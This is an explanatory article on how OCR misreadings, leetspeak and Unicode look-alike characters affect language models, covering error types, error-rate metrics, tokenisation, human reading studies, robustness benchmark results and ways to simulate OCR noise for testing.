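# Testing language models with OCR errors and leetspeak-style character substitutions

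## What OCR errors and look-alike substitutions are

Optical character recognition (OCR) is software that turns an image of text into machine-readable characters. Libraries use it on old newspapers, and offices use it on receipts and contracts. It misreads some letters, such as an l as the digit 1 or an m as the pair rn. People make similar substitutions on purpose when they write "l33t" for "leet", or replace a Latin letter with a Cyrillic one to get a word past a filter. A person can usually still read the result, but a language model receives a different sequence of symbols and may fail to interpret it correctly.

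Researchers test how character changes affect a model by giving it the same task with clean and damaged text and comparing the results. They often group misread letters, leetspeak and look-alike letters together as "noise", which is a little misleading because the three have different causes and leave different characters in the text. A good score on one may therefore not carry over to the others.

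### From page image to text

An OCR system does more than recognise letters. *OCR4all* (Reul, Christ and colleagues, 2019) divides the usual workflow for printed books into four steps. Preprocessing converts the image to black and white or grey, turns the page upright and may remove specks. Segmentation separates text from pictures, finds the individual lines and determines their reading order. Recognition then identifies the letters. Finally, post-correction repairs the output before further use, for example with a dictionary.

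For a long time, OCR engines recognised text one letter at a time, cutting each line into single printed shapes and classifying each shape separately. Tesseract, a widely used open-source engine, worked this way before version 4.0. The cutting step is prone to error. If uneven ink has left an old letter in pieces, the software classifies each piece as a separate letter. It also classifies two neighbouring letters as one when blurred edges make them touch.

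Newer engines read a whole line at a time. As Reul and colleagues describe the method, which Breuel and others introduced in 2013, the program scales the line to a fixed height and slices it into vertical strips one pixel wide. For each strip, a neural network gives a probability for every character in the alphabet, and a decoder turns these probabilities into text. The program doesn't have to decide in advance where each letter ends. But whether an engine reads by letter or by line, a smudged m still looks a lot like an r followed by an n.

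The *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) divides current OCR systems into two families. Pipelines analyse the layout, recognise each region and merge the results, while end-to-end systems use one model to transcribe the page image in a single pass. Pipelines "still remain widely adopted", according to *Unlimited OCR Works* (2026), though many now use a large language model to recognise the text and some also use one to find the regions. Pipelines held the top three places on OmniDocBench v1.6, a document-reading benchmark, until OvisOCR2, an end-to-end model, passed them with a score of 96.58, according to its developers. Many current systems are vision-language recognisers, which generate the transcription with a language model conditioned on the page image and so tend to err towards plausible words.

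Errors can enter at every stage. Mei, Islam and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Learning for OCR Text Correction*, repeat an older division into four sources:

- Scanning errors come from poor paper, poor print or a poor scanner.
- Zoning errors come from a complex layout, as when the software divides the columns wrongly.
- Segmentation errors come from broken or overlapping characters and unusual fonts.
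- Classification errors occur when the software has isolated the right patch of the image and assigns it the wrong character.

*OCR Error Correction Using Character Correction and Feature-Based Word Classification* (2016) describes a failure that occurs before most of these: the software does not detect the text at all, commonly because the image is poor or the words run into graphics. The British Newspaper Archive's *Complete FAQ List* describes the same problems from a practitioner's perspective, including narrow gutters between columns, Gothic type, misprints and deteriorated ink.

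The *HunyuanOCR Technical Report* (2025) criticizes OCR pipelines because an error in layout analysis carries over into every later step. For example, if the software misses the gap between two columns on a newspaper page, it reads straight across them and produces nonsense sentences, even if every letter is correct. A test that only swaps letters doesn't cover this kind of error.

### Kinds of recognition error

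The simplest error is a substitution of one character for another, such as 1 for l. *MultiOCR-QA* (Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025), a set of questions about digitised historical texts, quotes a German passage in which "Tagsatzungsgesandtschaft" (a parliamentary delegation) has become "Lagsatzungsgesandtschaft" and "Bürgermeister" has become "Bürgermeistet". The words have 24 and 13 letters, and only one letter in each is wrong, so a reader of German will probably guess both.

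OCR software can split one letter into several, as when it reads m as rn, or merge several into one, as when it reads cl as d. Human typists hardly ever make these errors, but they are some of the most typical in OCR. A simulator that replaces each letter with exactly one other letter cannot produce them because they change the number of characters.

OCR errors include insertions, which add a character that is not on the page, and deletions, which drop one that is. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2026) shows an insertion in which two recognisers add a hyphen to "covenant", producing "covenant-".

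An error that inserts or deletes a space changes the word boundaries. It can split one word in two or run two words together, as in the German passage, which has "undvon" for "und von". The frequency of these errors depends heavily on the collection, so no single mix of error types represents OCR in general. *A Simple and Practical Approach to Improve Misspellings in OCR Text* (2021) cites an estimate that boundary problems cause 17% of OCR errors. In the historical books used in *Neural OCR Post-Hoc Correction of Historical Corpora* (2021), wrongly inserted spaces made up 54% of the errors, missing spaces 3%, and misread words the remaining 43%.

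Any of these errors can happen to produce a valid word. *Survey of Post-OCR Processing Approaches* (Nguyen, Jatowt and colleagues, 2021) defines an error as a real-word error if the wrong output is in the dictionary, and as a non-word error if it is not. *OCR Post-Processing Error Correction Algorithm using Google Online Spelling Suggestion* (2012) gives an example of each. "Huw is your day" contains the non-word "Huw", which any spellchecker will flag. "How is you day" contains only valid English words, so somebody has to read the sentence to see that "you" is wrong. Vesalainen and colleagues checked the errors of their two recognisers against a list of words attested in eighteenth-century sources and found a substantial fraction of the errors on the list.

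### Leetspeak and Unicode confusables

Leetspeak is deliberate spelling with digits or symbols that resemble letters. It began in the 1980s on bulletin board systems, the dial-up computers where people left messages and exchanged files before the web. "Elite" status on such a system gave users access to folders, games and chat rooms closed to others. The word was shortened to "leet", which users then spelled 1337. One theory is that leetspeak began when users disguised words to get past filters that operators had set up against talk of hacking. The usual substitutions are 4 for a, 3 for e, 1 for i or l, 0 for o, 5 for s and 7 for t. Heavier forms build one letter from several characters, such as `/\/\` for M, and most people find more than a few words of this too hard to read.

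Leetspeak also has its own vocabulary ("pwned") and word endings, but these tests mostly concern the character swaps. Text-message shorthand such as "gr8" is different because the 8 stands for a sound and doesn't look like the letters it replaces.

Unicode confusables, also called homoglyphs, are different characters that look alike. The Unicode standard gives each character its own number, called a code point. Most fonts draw Latin a (U+0061) and Cyrillic а (U+0430) identically, but software treats them as different characters, so a plain search for "bank" will miss the word if its a is Cyrillic.

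"Look-alike character" is the general term for all such replacements, whether digit, symbol or foreign letter, and some resemble the original more closely than others. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) surveys the ways attackers alter text to make a model fail. One method picks replacements by their official Unicode descriptions, for example replacing "Latin small letter a" with "Latin small letter a with grave" (à), whose accent a reader will notice. According to the survey, visual replacements tend to be either almost indistinguishable or very obvious, depending on the font and the characters chosen.

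| | OCR error | Leetspeak | Unicode confusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what causes the change | The recogniser, misled by print, scan or layout | A writer | A writer, or a program that a writer runs |
| Which characters appear | Ordinary letters, digits and punctuation; spaces come and go | Digits and keyboard symbols | Characters with other code points, such as Cyrillic а |
| How many usually change | Under 1% of characters on favourable material, several per cent or more on poor newsprint | As many as the writer likes, from one letter to nearly all | Often a letter or two in a chosen word; a program can change them all |
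| Does the writer intend it? | No | Yes | Usually; a switch of keyboard can do it by accident |

A single OCR error can look the same as a single deliberate substitution. The survey by Roth and colleagues includes replacing cl with d as a deliberate trick, but this is also an ordinary OCR error. Similarly, a 0 in place of an o could come from a scanner or from someone writing leetspeak. The two are easier to tell apart in longer text, because a leetspeak writer who uses 3 for e tends to keep doing so, while an OCR system that misreads one e gets most of the others right.

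### Edit distance and error rates

All three kinds of damage can go on the same scale. An edit is the insertion, deletion or substitution of one character, and the edit distance between two strings (Levenshtein distance, in full) is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the correct text, the reference, gives the character error rate (CER). Nguyen and colleagues write it as

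CER = (I + S + D) / N

where I, S and D are the numbers of insertions, substitutions and deletions and N is the number of characters in the reference. The word error rate (WER) is the same ratio with words in the place of characters. Both can exceed 100% if the output contains enough material that the page did not.

When OCR reads "modern" as "rnodern", one substitution (m to r) and one insertion (n) make 2 edits in 6 characters, a CER of 33%. When it reads "clear" as "dear", one deletion and one substitution make 2 edits in 5 characters, a CER of 40%. A spellchecker will flag "rnodern" but miss "dear", because "dear" is a real word. Each example contains a single word, and that word is wrong, so the WER is 100% in both. The gap between CER and WER is wider when "und von" is read as "undvon". One missing space among 7 characters gives a CER of 14%, but both reference words are lost, so the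 WER is again 100%.

CER does not measure how easily a reader can understand or notice a change. Writing "l33t" for "leet" gives a CER of 50%, but anyone who knows the convention can read it. Replacing the "a" in "bank" with a Cyrillic "а" gives 25%, though the change is invisible. Ordinary punctuation causes the same problem because Unicode has several dashes and hyphens that look much alike. Vesalainen and colleagues converted them all to one plain hyphen before scoring, so that a difference in encoding would not count as a misreading.

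OCR errors can also be more edits away from the intended word than typing mistakes usually are. Mei and colleagues cite a 1964 estimate that roughly 80% of human misspellings are a single edit away. In their own material, a 1907 book on British birds, only about a quarter of the 2,698 misread words were that close. Half were two edits away, the minimum for a split or merged letter, and 26 words were ten or more away. "Yellowish" came out as "j^ellowish" and "minor" as ")iii>iof". These figures come from one book and one old OCR run, with mixed fonts and Latin bird names, so the exact shares will not hold elsewhere.

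Small character error rates do more harm to words than they seem to promise. Suppose a recogniser gets each character wrong with a probability of 2%, independently of the rest. A five-letter word comes through intact only if all five letters do, so the chance of damage is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^5 ≈ 0.096

or about 9.6% of five-letter words. For ten-letter words the same sum gives 18%.

Real errors are not independent, though. Vesalainen and colleagues ran two recognisers on about 10,000 lines of historical English print. Qwen, a vision-language model, had a CER of 0.60% and a WER of 2.48%, while TrOCR, a dedicated OCR model, had a CER of 1.05% and a WER of 3.89%. For five-letter words, the formula predicts WERs of 3.0% and 5.1%. The comparison is rough because real words vary in length, but lower measured WERs are what we would expect if errors cluster, with two or three in the same word. The gap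 is wider for TrOCR, which the study also found more prone to runs of errors after losing its place in the text.

On poor source material, word accuracy can be much lower than character accuracy. *Measuring Mass Text Digitization Quality and Usefulness* (Tanner, Muñoz and Ros, 2009) found that 78% of the words in the British Library's online archive of nineteenth-century newspapers were correct. If character errors were independent and every word had five letters, a character error rate of just under 5% would be enough to make the other 22% wrong. An archive's advertised "95% accuracy" could therefore be true of its characters even if more than one word in five was wrong.

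### Tokens

A language model does not work on letters directly. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the input into tokens, units from a fixed list that are often a word or part of one, and replaces each with a number. The model sees only the numbers. A common word such as "modern" may be a single token, while an unfamiliar string such as "rnodern" usually falls into several pieces, so altered spelling changes the model's input by more than the edit distance suggests. (Some authors use the word more loosely. For Roth and colleagues a token is any unit of text that an attacker might change, including a single character.)

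## Why readers cope and models may fail

### How quickly people recognise altered words

A person looking at "M4T3R14L" sees shapes, and a 4 is shaped much like an A. Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras (2008), in *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5*, measured how much this resemblance helps. They used masked priming, in which a string of characters (the prime) appears on a screen for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for most people to be aware of it. An undamaged string in capitals then replaces it, and the participant presses a button to say whether the new string is a real word. People answer faster if the prime has already brought the word to mind.

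The first experiment had 28 Spanish-speaking students and the second had 24, none of whom knew leetspeak. They saw 240 fairly common Spanish words of six to eight letters, mixed with 240 invented words. In the altered primes, digits or symbols replaced at least three letters. The table shows the average time, in milliseconds, that participants took to recognise a real word after each kind of prime, using MATERIAL as the example.

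| Prime | What replaces the letters | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATERIAL | Nothing | 651 | 558 |
| M4T3R14L | Look-alike digits | 655 | 563 |
| MΔT€R!ΔL | Look-alike symbols | 649 | 556 |
| MOTURUOL | Other letters | 668 | 607 |
| M6T2R76L | Other digits | not used | 599 |
| M□T%R?□L | Other symbols | not used | 581 |

The leetspeak prime worked almost as well as the word itself, and the differences of 4 and 5 milliseconds were not statistically significant. Symbols worked just as well as digits, so the effect comes from the shape of the character. Digits that don't resemble the letters helped much less. Unrelated letters worked worst, probably because they bring other words to mind.

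People also confuse rn with m, a typical OCR error. In *Can I Order a Burger at rnacdonalds.com?*, Marcet and Perea (2018) used the same technique with 240 Spanish words that have an m or a d in the middle. For example, DOCUMENTO followed "documento", "docurnento" or "docusnento". Participants recognised it faster after "docurnento" than after "docusnento", and nearly as fast as after the correct spelling. This was true both in Tahoma, which has narrow gaps between letters, and in Calibri, which has wider ones.

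Marcet and Perea took their prediction from the Bayesian Reader, a theory of word recognition by Norris and Kinoshita. According to the theory, a reader is at first unsure which letters are on the page, what order they are in and how many there are. This uncertainty fades as the reader takes in more visual evidence. Someone may therefore take "jugde" for "judge" and notice the mistake a moment later.

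These experiments show that a brief glimpse of an altered word can activate the right one. They don't show that people can read a page of such words at normal speed, or understand and remember it as well as ordinary text. Participants were timed on their response to a clean word that followed the altered one, not on reading the altered word itself. The words were also fairly common, and most were long enough to leave several letters intact. Perea and colleagues presented them one at a time, rather than in sentences, to exclude help from context. They also suggest that the effect could be much weaker if a word contained several digits in a row or consisted only of digits.

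### What a tokeniser does to an altered word

A language model that takes text as input receives no information about the shapes of characters. Its tokeniser gives 4 and A different numbers, and those numbers don't show that 4 looks more like A than 7 does. If a model connects 4 with A, it must have learned the connection from text in which people used one for the other.

Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding. Before training, a program splits a large body of text into single bytes, then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new unit until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Because this process favours frequent sequences, the OCR error "rnodern" usually splits into more pieces than "modern".

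*Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "apepl", a scrambled "apple". A tokeniser may split it into "ap", "e" and "pl". None of these pieces has a meaning related to fruit, and "pl" doesn't show where its two letters belong in the word. Inserting an invisible character after every letter has a more drastic effect. The word "the" becomes six tokens, one for each letter and one for each invisible character.

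Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, measured this fragmentation for leetspeak. They took 19,816 English prompts, replaced every a, b, e, g, i, l, o, s and t with a digit, and divided each prompt's character count by its token count. Ordinary English has a high ratio. In their example, GPT-4o's tokeniser splits a 613-character English passage into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token.

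They then looked for the ratio that best separated normal prompts from altered ones, which included leetspeak and four other encodings, such as reversed text. The best cut-off was 2.69 characters per token for Qwen 3, 2.71 for Llama 3.2, 2.81 for Gemma 3 and 2.92 for GPT-4o. With these cut-offs, they distinguished leetspeak from normal prompts with 99.4% to 99.8% accuracy. A 600-character leetspeak prompt will therefore nearly always take more than 200 tokens, whereas normal English would take 125 at the ratio in their example.

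These figures describe prompts in which every eligible letter has changed. One altered word in a long prompt barely changes the average, so Zychlinski and Kainan also slide a five-token window along the text to find altered passages. A low ratio does not prove that text is damaged, because undamaged Chinese and Arabic also produce low ratios. The ratio also describes only the tokeniser's output, and a model may still interpret the tokens correctly.

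### How a model puts the pieces back together

A language model keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token. Each of the model's layers updates this list with information from earlier tokens, so by the last piece of a broken word, the model can have combined information from all the pieces. *SUBTOKENTEST* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of tasks that depend on individual characters, cites earlier studies in which models gradually assembled such pieces into a representation of the whole word.

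Hou and colleagues looked for the letters themselves in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 28 layers. They took 39,831 English words and trained a simple classifier, known as a linear probe, for each layer. From the hidden state of a word's last token, the probe had to predict how often each letter occurs in the word. They repeated this with three other sets of strings:

- altered words, in which each letter had a 90% chance of becoming a Unicode confusable
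- random letters
- random symbols

Before the first layer, the probes did poorly because the last token had not received any information from the other tokens. Their scores rose sharply within the first two or three layers. Normal words and strings of symbols remained the easiest to read out, followed by altered words and then random letters. Scores for altered words rose again after about the twentieth layer, while those for normal words stayed level. As a check, Hou and colleagues also trained probes on hidden states shuffled between words, and these probes scored only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

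A fair amount of information about the letters survives fragmentation, though less when the letters are look-alikes. Hou and colleagues see this as part of the reason models have more trouble with altered text. But a count of letters doesn't capture their order, so "dear" and "read" have the same count. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. Because the researchers trained a separate probe on the altered words, the probe may have learned which look-alike stands for which letter. The experiment covers only one fairly small model and no leetspeak digits.

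Identifying a word often takes context as well as its letters. One of the scrambled problems in Zhuo and colleagues' study begins "A bero tskea 2 tsolb of uelb frebi". The letters of "tskea" can spell "takes", "steak", "skate" or "stake", and those of "tsolb" can spell "bolts" or "blots", but only "A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber" makes sense as a sentence about cloth. The robe also takes half as much white fiber, and the task is to find the total number of bolts. In the study's example, the model correctly answers 3.

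### A test with typos, shuffled letters and invisible characters

Zhuo and colleagues built their test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. They damaged the problems in three ways and counted how many the models still solved.

For typos, they deleted a letter from the middle of each selected word, then replaced a character with one that looks similar or is close to it on the keyboard, then swapped two neighbouring characters, and finally inserted a random letter. For shuffles, they put all the letters of each selected word in random order. They applied each method to 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the eligible words. Only words longer than two characters and made up entirely of English letters were eligible, so the numbers in the problems stayed intact.

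The third method leaves the text looking unchanged to a person. It adds one, two or three variation selectors after every visible character, including spaces. Software normally uses these invisible Unicode characters to choose which form of the preceding character to display.

The table shows the percentage of problems that some of the models solved, as reported in the February 2026 version of the paper. DeepSeek-Reasoner works through a problem at length before answering. The Qwen3 models have an equivalent "thinking" mode, but it was switched off for these results.

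| Model | Clean | Typos, 30% | Typos, 100% | Shuffled, 30% | Shuffled, 100% | 1 invisible | 3 invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 74.8 | 16.0 | 91.9 | 90.4 | 88.5 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 69.0 | 11.9 | 87.5 | 82.6 | 82.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 50.3 | 3.3 | 85.7 | 71.6 | 66.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 48.2 | 1.1 | 71.6 | 40.7 | 43.4 | 2.6 |
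| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 62.5 | 6.9 | 79.8 | 35.8 | 10.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.0 | 17.2 | 0.6 | 26.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 90.4% of the problems with every eligible word shuffled, but only 16.0% with typos in every eligible word. Zhuo and colleagues say this is because a shuffled word still contains all its letters, while typos remove some and add wrong ones. Of the four types of typo, deletion did the most harm on its own and insertion the least. No single type reduced accuracy by more than 40%, but together they made the problems almost impossible to solve.

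The paper's "typos" are severe. In its example, "world" becomes "w0adl", which is four edits away, a character error rate of 80%. OCR text can have just as many wrong words, and more than a fifth were wrong in the British Library newspapers that Tanner and colleagues examined. But the misread words are usually less garbled than "w0adl". Even in the old run that Mei and colleagues studied, about three-quarters of them were within two edits of the original. The typo scores therefore underestimate how well models would handle typical OCR errors.

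The ranking of the models also changes with the kind of damage. Zhuo and colleagues describe the Llama models as generally less robust than Qwen3 and DeepSeek. This is true for invisible characters, where Llama-3.1-70B solved 10.0% and the smaller Qwen3-30B solved 43.4%, but with typos in 30% of the words, Llama did better than both Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B. The comparison between families also isn't quite even, because DeepSeek and Qwen received their instructions in Chinese and Llama in English.

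Larger models usually did better than smaller ones of the same family. Extended reasoning mostly helped too. It raised Qwen3-235B's score from 50.3% to 68.4% with typos in 30% of the words, but lowered it from 71.6% to 58.0% when every eligible word was shuffled. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well score higher.

### How far broken tokens explain the losses

Tokenisation may explain some of these failures. Hou and colleagues trace the well-known failure to count the r's in "strawberry" mainly to tokenisation, and altered spelling breaks up a word's usual tokens. But typos also change the letters, so we cannot tell from a low score which of the two changes caused it.

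Zhuo and colleagues tested the effect of unusual token boundaries alone by giving models problems with no corrupted characters. When every character was its own token, Qwen3-30B solved 91.4% of the problems, compared with 94.1% normally, and Llama-3.1-70B solved 88.3%, compared with 93.6%. When each word was split at a random point and the halves were tokenised separately, each model's score fell by less than one percentage point.

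For these models, fragmentation explains only a small part of the damage. Cutting everything into single characters lowered Qwen3-30B's score by less than 3 points, while typos in 30% of the words lowered it by 46 and adding one invisible character after each visible one lowered it by 51. Fragmentation hurts small models more. Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.9% to 24.0% on clean text cut into single characters. This fits with the difficulty of counting letters, because a model can use the word "strawberry" correctly without having its spelling readily available.

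Token boundaries can still greatly reduce accuracy when the text also contains noise. In a further experiment, the researchers inserted a visible capital A after every character instead of an invisible one. Qwen3-30B solved only 3.2% of the problems, fewer than when they inserted two As. They found that the tokeniser often merged a single A with the letter next to it, so that one token contained both noise and text. When they forced every character into its own token, one A no longer led to worse results than two.

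Broken tokens therefore seem fairly harmless to a large model as long as each piece contains only correct letters. OCR errors often put wrong letters in the pieces. In "rnodern", the wrong letters "rn" are ordinary letters, so a tokeniser can easily merge them with the letters around them.

Varied noise also seems harder to ignore than regular noise. The main test chose at random among Unicode's 256 variation selectors. In one comparison, Qwen3-30B scored 2.2% with all 256 selectors and 67.1% with a single selector used throughout. If the same is true of visible characters, a model should find it easier to follow a writer who always uses 3 for e than a scan with different errors on every line, but this experiment did not test that.

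### Explicit and implicit recovery

A model can deal with damaged text explicitly, by writing out a clean version before it solves the problem, or implicitly, by recovering the meaning within its layers. Zhuo and colleagues found evidence of both.

When Qwen3-30B was given problems with one invisible character after each visible one, it wrote out a correct clean version of the problem in 22.4% of its answers and a faulty one in 44.9%. In the other 32.7%, it went straight to the solution. The researchers used the model itself to help sort the answers into these groups. Of the answers that included a rewritten problem, whether or not the rewrite was correct, 49.6% were right, compared with about a third of the answers without one.

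But this average covers both correct and faulty rewrites. The model got 93% of problems right after a correct rewrite but only 28% after a faulty one, which is no better than not rewriting at all. The problems it rewrote correctly may have been the ones it could already read.

Changing the instructions gives stronger evidence. An instruction to first remove the meaningless characters raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and a prompt with a worked example raised it to 78.8%. Llama-3.1-70B went from 10.0% to 16.2% with the instruction and to 50.8% with the example. The new instruction also revealed that the text contained invisible characters, which may account for some of the gain. With three invisible characters after each visible one, Qwen3-30B reached only 8.5% even with the example.

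Rewriting made less difference when the damage was visible. With 30% of the words shuffled, Qwen3-30B solved 76.0% of the problems when it had to rewrite them and 68.8% when it was not allowed to. With typos in 30% of the words, the figures were 48.7% and 47.6%. Zhuo and colleagues count this as an improvement too, but the difference is about 15 problems out of some 1,300, which could easily be chance. Since the model did nearly as well without rewriting, most of its recovery must come from something else.

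The form of the rewritten text also supports this. The model apparently identified the word "the" before writing it, since it produced the word as one whole token rather than letter by letter, even after an example in which every letter was separate. When the researchers gave models clean text split into single characters, the models neither commented on the strange input nor tried to reassemble it in their answers.

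It is less clear how the layers do this. Zhuo and colleagues found that some parts of Qwen3-14B's attention mechanism, which determines how strongly each token draws on the others, concentrate on the real characters and largely ignore the invisible ones. They observed this with three invisible characters after each visible one, a condition in which the model solved only 0.3% of the problems, so attending to the right characters is evidently not enough. The researchers suggest that models tolerate shuffled letters because the way they encode position keeps neighbouring characters close together, but they did not test this by changing the encoding.

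Whatever the mechanism is, it doesn't work like a fixed rule for deleting noise, which would work equally well on text of any length. In one experiment, an irrelevant story preceded each problem. With one invisible character after each visible one, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 43.4% without a story to 5.2% with the longest version. Accuracy did not decline this way with partial typos or shuffles. A test that uses only short passages can therefore miss a weakness that appears in longer documents, at least for invisible characters.

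### Damage that context can and cannot undo

The numbers in all these maths problems were left intact, which matters a great deal when interpreting the scores. If the "2" in the robe problem had become an "8", the sentence would still make sense, but the answer would be 12. A model that answered 12 would have read the text correctly and still got the original problem wrong.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for weighing evidence, shows why words and numbers differ here. For each word that the writer may have intended,

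P(word | what we see, context) ∝ P(what we see | word) × P(word | context)

The first factor on the right is the chance that this word would appear as the observed string. The second is the chance that the word belongs in the sentence.

Suppose that a recogniser misreads "clear" as "dear" 1% of the time and reads "dear" correctly 98% of the time, and that "clear" is 10,000 times as likely as "dear" after "the sky was". If the output is "The sky was dear", the context easily outweighs the printed letters, because the odds in favour of "clear" are 10,000 × 0.01 / 0.98, or about 100 to 1.

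Suppose a page has "The total is £1,300" and the recogniser outputs "The total is £1,800". If the recogniser turns a 3 into an 8 once in a hundred times and gets an 8 right 98 times in a hundred, and nothing else in the document favours either amount, the odds are 98 to 1 in favour of the wrong amount, £1,800. Being better at reading damaged text would not help, because accepting £1,800 is sensible given the evidence available.

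How easily a reader can correct a wrong character depends on how many of the possible alternatives make sense. Changing one letter of "modern" to another letter can produce 150 different strings, and hardly any of them are English words. Changing one digit of a three-digit amount can produce 27, and nearly all of them are valid amounts. Product codes and account numbers have the same problem. Names are a little easier, since some strings are unlikely as names, but "Hansen" and "Hanson" are both common, and a reader can rarely tell from the sentence which of them signed a contract.

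Leetspeak can destroy information too. Zychlinski and Kainan's substitution table turns both i and l into 1, so a 1 in the altered text could originally have been an i, an l or the number itself. The word "bill" becomes "8111". The context makes the word fairly obvious in "p4y 7h3 8111", but in a list of invoice numbers "8111" would look like another number.

Whether a reader can recover the original text also depends on the rest of the document. A name that the OCR system misread once may appear correctly on the next page. A reader can check an invoice total against the individual items, and some codes, such as ISBNs, contain a check digit that reveals most single errors. A test therefore needs to record which facts a reader can still work out from the damaged text, so that it doesn't count missing evidence as a failure of the model.

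People are also vulnerable to this second kind of damage. They quickly read rn as m, which helps them understand "docurnent" but can send them to the wrong website. Marcet and Perea warn that scammers can exploit this with addresses such as "rnicrosoft.com", which looks much like "microsoft.com".

The common claim that people can read what models can't is also hard to check against these experiments, because the psychologists tested people on single words and Zhuo and colleagues tested models on whole problems. Zhuo and colleagues describe the fully shuffled text as almost unreadable to humans, which seems plausible, but they did not ask any humans to solve the problems. People who correct OCR text also usually have the scanned page in front of them. Without it, they would be no better than a model at knowing that £1,800 should have been £1,300.

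## How to simulate OCR errors

Most test questions for language models exist only as clean text, so to test how OCR errors affect the answers, a researcher has to add errors that resemble those of real OCR. The easiest method swaps letters using a short list, and the most realistic one uses scanned pages that have also been transcribed by hand. Whatever the method, the researcher first has to decide which kind of OCR to imitate, because an old engine reading newspaper microfilm and a current vision-language recogniser make different errors.

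### Substitution tables

A substitution table lists characters that OCR software tends to confuse, such as O and 0 or l and 1. A program picks some of the words in a text and replaces some of the characters in each with entries from the table.

nlpaug, a Python library for altering text, has a tool of this kind named OcrAug. By default, it alters 30% of the words, up to a maximum of ten, and 30% of the characters in each of those words, with a minimum of two. It skips characters that have no entry in the table and chooses at random among the replacements for the others. Users can also supply their own table.

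With its default settings, OcrAug damages a smaller share of the words in long texts than in short ones. It alters six words (30%) in a 20-word question, but stops at ten in a 500-word passage, which is a WER of only 2%. A model could therefore seem to cope better with long passages simply because they contain proportionally less damage. The defaults also set a minimum of two altered characters per word, so the tool will normally damage two letters in a six-letter word, although 30% would be fewer than two. Users have to change these defaults to get single misreadings such as "Bürgermeistet".

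In *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) extended OcrAug's table of confusable characters from 12 groups to 36. They changed one to three characters in each altered word, and varied the number of altered words to produce four ranges of word error rate (WER): below 10%, 10–20%, 20–30% and 30–40%.

The main advantage of a table is convenience, since it needs no OCR software or scanned pages. The researcher also knows exactly which characters changed, so it is easy to protect the numbers and names that a question depends on. But a plain list doesn't show how often each confusion occurs. If the table gives both 1 and I as replacements for l, OcrAug uses them equally often, even if a real OCR engine produces one more often than the other.

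OcrAug also makes only substitutions, so it never drops a letter, adds a stray mark or joins two words. A custom table could probably turn m into rn, but the tool cannot turn rn into m because it looks up one character at a time. If most of the table pairs letters with digits, the output ("b1ue", "c0rn") looks a lot like leetspeak. A model that has learned to read leetspeak may then do better on the test than on real OCR text.

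### Building a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix adds the missing frequencies. For each true character, it gives the probability of each character that the recogniser outputs. Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2020), in *NAT*, used one to test programs that find the names of people, places and organisations in text. The matrix takes four steps to build:

1. Collect OCR text together with a corrected transcription of the same pages.
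2. Align the two versions character by character, with as few edits as possible.
3. Count how often each true character lines up with each output character.
4. Divide each count by the total for the true character.

The last step gives

P(output | true) = count(true → output) / count(true)

Insertions and deletions need an extra symbol, ε, which stands for "no character". If the recogniser drops an l, the alignment pairs l with ε. If it adds a full stop that isn't on the page, the alignment pairs ε with the full stop. The matrix has a column for ε, which holds the chance of deleting each character, and a row for ε, which holds the chance of inserting each character. Since the recogniser can insert a character in any gap between letters, the total for the ε row is the number of gaps.

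Suppose the transcription contains 10,000 l's. The recogniser read 9,700 correctly, 200 as 1 and 60 as I, and omitted 40. The table shows the resulting row of the matrix, and the same row with twice as many errors.

| True character l | Count | Probability | Errors doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read as l | 9,700 | 97% | 94% |
| Read as 1 | 200 | 2% | 4% |
| Read as I | 60 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Lost (ε) | 40 | 0.4% | 0.8% |

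To make the damage worse or milder, the researcher multiplies every error probability by the same factor and assigns the remaining probability to the correct character. Here the errors add up to 3%, so doubling them leaves the correct character with 94%. The mix of errors stays the same, so a 1 is still more than three times as likely as an I. Real pages may not follow this pattern, since a badly faded page probably loses more letters instead of just producing more of the same confusions. A matrix built from pages of the right quality is therefore better than one scaled far from its original error rate.

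To damage a word, Namysl and colleagues put an ε before the first character and after every character. For each symbol in this longer string, they draw a replacement from the matching row of the matrix. Then they remove every ε that is left. For example, "tall" becomes

ε t ε a ε l ε l ε

and one possible draw is

ε t ε a ε 1 ε ε .

which gives "ta1." after the ε's are gone. The first l has become a 1, the second has disappeared, and the last gap has gained a full stop. Most draws change nothing.

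Namysl and colleagues took their matrix from a large collection of documents processed with Tesseract. The most common errors are confusions of similar shapes, such as 1 for I and a full stop for a comma. The damaged text includes "lerusalem" for "Jerusalem", "DIVISIOW" for "DIVISION" and "Po'land" for "Poland". The CER was about 9% in both English and German. They assumed that people can still work out what a damaged word refers to at a CER of up to 20%, but did not test this.

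A confusion matrix is less reliable for rare characters because their error rates are estimated from few examples. If a transcription contains 20 capital Q's and the recogniser read them all correctly, a simulation based on the matrix will never introduce an error in a Q. But a recogniser that misreads 14% of Q's would read all 20 correctly about 5% of the time. It may help to pool the counts for similar rare characters, or to give each one a small chance of error.

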